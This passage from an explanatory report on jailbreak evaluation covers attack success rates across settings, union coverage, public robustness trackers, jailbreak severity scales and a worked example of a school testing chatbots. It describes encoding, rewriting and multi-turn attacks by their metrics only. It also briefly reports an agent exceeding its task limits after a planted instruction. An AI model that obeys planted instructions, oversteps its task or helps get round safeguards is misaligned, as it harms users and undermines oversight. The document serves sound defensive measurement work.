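
She should also release the result for every goal in every cell. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, which proposes a similar list, points out that papers often print success rates for several settings without showing which goals the attacks achieved in each one. Readers then can't calculate union coverage.

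Harm and the resources an attack requires need separate columns. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an attack success rate (ASR) already combines how far the model complied, how severe the result was, what resources it took to obtain and how much it depended on the set-up. A composite score with more components would make it even harder to see which of these had changed.

### The highest rate, the mean and the union

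Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose union coverage together with a second figure, the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM):

VSM = (highest ASR − mean ASR) ÷ highest ASR

The VSM is 0 if every setting works equally well, and it approaches 1 if only one of many settings works. To try it out, the researchers varied two parameters of an attack that encodes the harmful request, using six values for each. They ran all 36 settings once on each of 100 HarmBench goals.

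| Model | Highest ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The best setting's 81% success rate on Mistral-7B is about five times the attack's typical rate, so a paper that reported only that figure could overstate how often the attack works for someone who copies it without tuning. It would also understate the risk from someone who tries every setting, because the attack succeeded under another setting on each of the 19 goals that the best setting missed.

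This grid varies only the attack, but both measures work the same way for a grid that also varies system prompts, tools or conversation length.

### Weak settings and repeated tries

The VSM depends heavily on which settings the tester includes. On Mistral-7B, six of the 36 settings had ASRs between 49% and 81%, and the VSM for those six alone is 0.19. Including the other 30, half of which had an ASR of zero, raises the VSM to 0.80, but the attack is no less dangerous. A researcher could make a rival's attack look erratic by adding settings that nobody would use.

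The VSM can't exceed 1 − 1/n for n settings, so values from grids of different sizes are not comparable. The limit is 0.5 for two settings and 0.97 for 36.

The paper's other case treats attempt budgets as settings. In this attack, a second language model rewrites the request for up to three rounds, using one of three templates. Counting each number of rounds as a separate setting gives nine settings and a VSM of 0.43 on Mistral-7B. But six of the nine use the same templates with fewer rounds. When every template gets three rounds, the ASRs are 53%, 55% and 69%, and the VSM falls to 0.14.

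The VSM can rise when a developer makes a model safer. If all 36 cells have an ASR of 80% and she reduces 35 of them to zero, the VSM rises from 0 to 0.97. A low VSM also doesn't make an attack more threatening. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal compare an attack that has a highest ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 with one that has a highest ASR of 50% and a VSM of 0.2. The mean ASRs are 16% and 40%, so the second attack is more dependable across settings, but an attacker who knows which setting produced the 80% will choose the first. Readers can calculate the VSM from the highest and mean ASRs, which are more informative than the VSM alone.

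A different problem with union coverage is that adding cells can raise it but never lower it. The 100% on Mistral-7B used 36 responses per goal, while the best setting's 81% used one. A fair comparison would also give that setting 36 responses per goal, but Maple, Kumar and Tapwal did not run that test. The result could be anywhere from 81%, if the same 19 goals fail every time, to 100%. The test would need at most 665 more responses, because only those 19 goals need rerunning, with up to 35 more tries each.

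The published grid provides some evidence that variety helped. The best setting shares one of its two parameter values with five strong settings, which average 63% success, and the other with five weak settings, which average 21%. Adding the five strong settings raises coverage from 81% to 95%, while adding the five weak ones instead raises it to 96%. The weak settings succeeded a third as often but reached about as many new goals, so they probably succeeded on different goals. However, random mistakes by the judge would produce a similar pattern, because a false success is as likely on a hard goal as on an easy one, and these mistakes accumulate when successes are combined across settings.

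A graph of coverage against the number of cells can also mislead. The paper's curves start with the best setting and add whichever remaining setting contributes most at each step, an order known only after the test. An attacker who picks her first setting at random would start at about 16% coverage, not 81%. A curve averaged over random orders better reflects the coverage she could expect.

### What public trackers report

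The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced AI developers, says that developers test their safeguards both individually and as whole systems. But developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with its predecessor's, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes, so a buyer choosing between companies has to rely on outside trackers.

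Gray Swan runs single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 54 models and publishes the chance that a single attempt breaks each model. In November 2026, the chance for biological weapons was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. A single-attempt rate leaves a persistent attacker's chances uncertain. Over ten attempts, the chance of a break could be anywhere from 2.9% to about 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra and from 6.2% to about 47% for Gemini 4 Neon, so the order of the two models could reverse.

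Gray Swan's public competitions show how much the attacker matters. In the one that ended on November 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, achieved any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages, but 2.8% still isn't the success rate of a typical participant or a skilled one.

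*Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the Safety Index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026. The Index combines five evaluations. One applies common adversarial techniques, and another derives from *FORTRESS* (2025), in which experts wrote adversarial prompts and paired each with a harmless one. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

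This kind of combined score prevents a model from getting the top score by refusing everything, but it can hide large differences in risk. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts for two-thirds of the score and answering harmless ones counts for one-third. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3, and so would one that refuses 90% and answers 88%. The second model fails to refuse ten times as many harmful requests, so a school should look at the two components separately.

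Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, where any filters count towards the score, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This matches the access a motivated attacker can get in each case. The open-weight results are less useful to a company that will host such a model behind its own filters.

The UK AI Security Institute has used a rougher measure, the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Here, a universal jailbreak is an attack that gets accurate harmful help from the model throughout a process requiring many exchanges. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second more than seven hours. The team had jailbroken every model it had tested. Times also varied within a single model, from about five hours for biological misuse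 to about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

Expert time is the only one of these measures that directly describes an adaptive attacker's effort, but it depends on who the experts are and what they already know. The 10-minute result came from a public attack the team already had, so it partly measures how well an old attack carried over. A single campaign is also only one trial, and another team might have needed two hours or twenty hours.

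| Source | Headline figure | Conditions varied |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Chance of a break in one attempt | Kind of weapon, single or multiple turns |
| Artificial Analysis | Weighted mean of refusals and harmless answers | Plain or adversarial request, kind of harm |
| Davies | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Attack (adaptive), kind of harm, provider, access |
| MLCommons | Resilience gap | With or without an attack |

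None of these headline figures separates the effect of a system prompt or of tools. Artificial Analysis lists malicious tool calls as a subject for later versions. xAI gives slightly more detail by reporting separate rates for user and system-prompt jailbreaks.

### Rating how bad a success is

An attack success rate (ASR) gives a vague answer and a working cyberattack the same weight. Developers and researchers also disagree about how severe a jailbreak is after it has been reported. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes that AI companies listen to reports from FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute how serious the findings are and decide alone when to act on them.

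In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, under which it scores each jailbreak on four axes. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the scale as a tool for discussions between companies and governments.

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools she already has.
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on.
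- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total score gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak stays at level 0 regardless of its other scores. Assessors may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak combines with other known jailbreaks to create a materially worse risk.

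That rule is the scale's only explicit allowance for combinations, and it depends on someone noticing the connection. The scale also rates only jailbreaks that have already been found, so it can't replace measuring how often a model fails. A rating can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool or model could find the flaw then. The same jailbreak would now score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

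In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks that also covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities.

Testers should grade agents on a scale based on what the agents did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action in an agent's run after a planted instruction. One defence had an attack-success rate of zero, yet an agent using it still exceeded the limits of its task. A panel of language-model judges mostly agreed with the scale's grades but tended to miss chains of actions that grew steadily worse, so testers should grade those from the log. For cyber tasks, *CyberDualEval* grades what the output enables and how much work remains before it could do harm. Its lowest level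 is a demonstration that a bug exists, which only an expert could develop into an attack.

### Objections to compound testing

Cost is the most obvious objection. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal reply that researchers often run many settings anyway to choose the one they report, so publishing the rest costs little. But they also say they left out closed frontier models because of the expense. Their grid for the encoding attack took 3,600 responses per model, which would cost $72 at two cents each. A company that sells a model can afford even ten times that. Human labels and working tool set-ups cost more, and reporting existing tests more fully doesn't reduce that expense.

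Compound tests can also make results harder to compare. If every tester chooses her own 36 cells, no two reports will match, and if everyone uses the same 36, developers can train their models to pass them. Using a fixed core test with a rotating compound set reduces both problems. The core's goals, judge, cells and attempt budget stay the same from year to year. For each release, the organisers draw the rotating cells at random from a published list of reachable conditions and keep the goals private.

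To compare two releases, the organisers run the old model on the new rotating set as well. Otherwise a change in the score could come from harder cells. A model that improves on the core but not on the rotating set has probably been trained too closely to the test. MLCommons (2026) similarly plans to update its list of attack types as new attacks appear while keeping results stable over time.

A more serious objection is that publishing a table of the combinations where a model is weak helps attackers. Maple and colleagues accept this objection for jailbreak benchmarks in general and single out open-weight models, which nobody can patch centrally once people have downloaded them. They would decide what to release according to how severe a weakness is, how widely it transfers and whether anyone can fix it. Public reports could still contain overall results, model versions, broad attack classes,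 scoring methods and uncertainty.

A company that uses the model needs some detail about dangerous combinations so it can avoid them. The tester can separate the factors the company controls from those the attacker controls. For example, she can tell companies that long conversations with web search are risky, which helps them configure their products, and identify the attack only by a code. The developer and an independent auditor receive the key that matches codes to attacks.

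The tester should leave out the worst cell as unrealistic if it requires access that no attacker has. If an attacker can reach it, the tester should keep it even if ordinary users never reach it, because attackers look for unusual conditions.

The opposite objection is that only the highest ASR matters, because a competent attacker will use the best setting. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal call this the strongest argument against their proposal, and reply that the best setting fails on some goals where other settings succeed. That is a good reason to publish union coverage, but not the mean, which is almost useless to a well-informed attacker. The mean is still useful for estimating harm from people who copy attacks without tuning them, and for checking whether a researcher's best result was typical.

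### When a default score still ranks models correctly

A buyer choosing between two models only needs to know which is safer. Default scores can show this even if each one is far too high or too low.

Suppose model A has a default ASR of 2% and model B has 6%, and real use multiplies both models' odds of failure by eight. The true rates are then about 14% and 34%, so the default scores were far too low but ranked the models correctly. B's default odds are 3.1 times A's, so the order would reverse only if real use multiplied A's odds by a factor more than 3.1 times as large as B's. Rankings therefore stay the same when the gap between models is large and conditions affect the models similarly.

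The same conditions often affect models differently. In Cisco's tests, Gemini 3 Pro had a much lower ASR than Nova Lite under single-turn attacks and a much higher one under multi-turn attacks. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal found a similar reversal between attacks. Mistral-7B was more vulnerable than Qwen3-0.6B under the encoding attack and less vulnerable under the rewriting attack, whether measured by highest rate, mean or union coverage.

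| Attack | Model | Highest ASR | Mean ASR | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Encoding | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Rewriting | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Rewriting | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |

With 100 goals, the small differences in the last two rows could be partly noise. The encoding result may also reflect ability, since a model with 0.6 billion parameters may struggle to learn the code. Still, the ranking here depended on the choice of attack, not on the summary measure.

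A tester can easily check a default ranking by running every candidate model in the default condition and in four or five compound cells that matter to the buyer. If the order holds in all of them, by margins larger than the sampling error, the buyer can use the default ranking. If several models score zero in the default condition, only the harder cells can separate them. Deciding whether any of the models is safe enough to use always requires results from the real conditions, because that decision depends on each model's absolute score.

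### A school chooses a chatbot

The figures in this example are invented. A school is choosing between two hosted models. Its system prompt is fixed and pupils can't change the weights, but the school still has to decide whether to allow long conversations and web search. In the default condition, model A has an ASR of 1% and model B has an ASR of 3%.

Before testing, the school sets two limits. The average ASR over harmful requests must be below 5% at one try, and the upper end of the 95% interval for ASR at ten tries must be below 15% in every cell a persistent pupil can reach. The school then tests 200 goals in each cell, using attacks that pupils might copy from the internet. It also uses a pilot to estimate how often harmful requests would arrive in each cell.

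| Cell | Share of harmful requests | Model A, one try | Model B, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversation, no search | 70% | 2% | 4% |
| Short conversation, search | 15% | 4% | 5% |
| Long conversation, no search | 10% | 12% | 6% |
| Long conversation, search | 5% | 30% | 8% |

The averages are 4.7% for A and 4.6% for B, so both models meet the first limit and neither is preferable on that measure. Model A clearly fails the second limit, because its worst cell reaches 30% with a single try. Model B also fails it, because attacks in its worst cell succeed on 21% of goals within ten tries.

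The school can change the cells as well as the model. If it ends every conversation after a few messages, only the first two rows remain. Assuming that the same harmful requests then arrive in short conversations, the average falls to 2.4% for A and 4.2% for B. The school runs ten tries on 200 new goals in the search cell, the weaker of the two that remain. Model A fails on 9% of goals (interval 6% to 14%) and B on 11% (interval 7% to 16%). Only A meets both limits, but B misses narrowly and a larger test might clear it.

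A pupil might alternate between the two cells, so the school also tries each goal five times with search and five times without. This reaches 8% of the goals on model A, slightly fewer than ten tries with search reach, so alternating gives her no advantage.

Teachers then read the successful responses. Most are crude jokes or finished homework, but two give advice on self-harm, and the school had decided in advance that even one of those would delay the launch. The school turns on the provider's self-harm filter and tests 100 new goals on that subject, and none succeeds. Up to about 3% of such goals could still succeed, so a staff member will review any conversation the filter flags.

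The school also checks that A still answers ordinary homework questions under the new limits. If pupils need long conversations for their work, neither model passes as tested, and the school has to add safeguards or wait for a better model. If the provider replaces A with a new version, the school should rerun the tests in both remaining cells before pupils use it.
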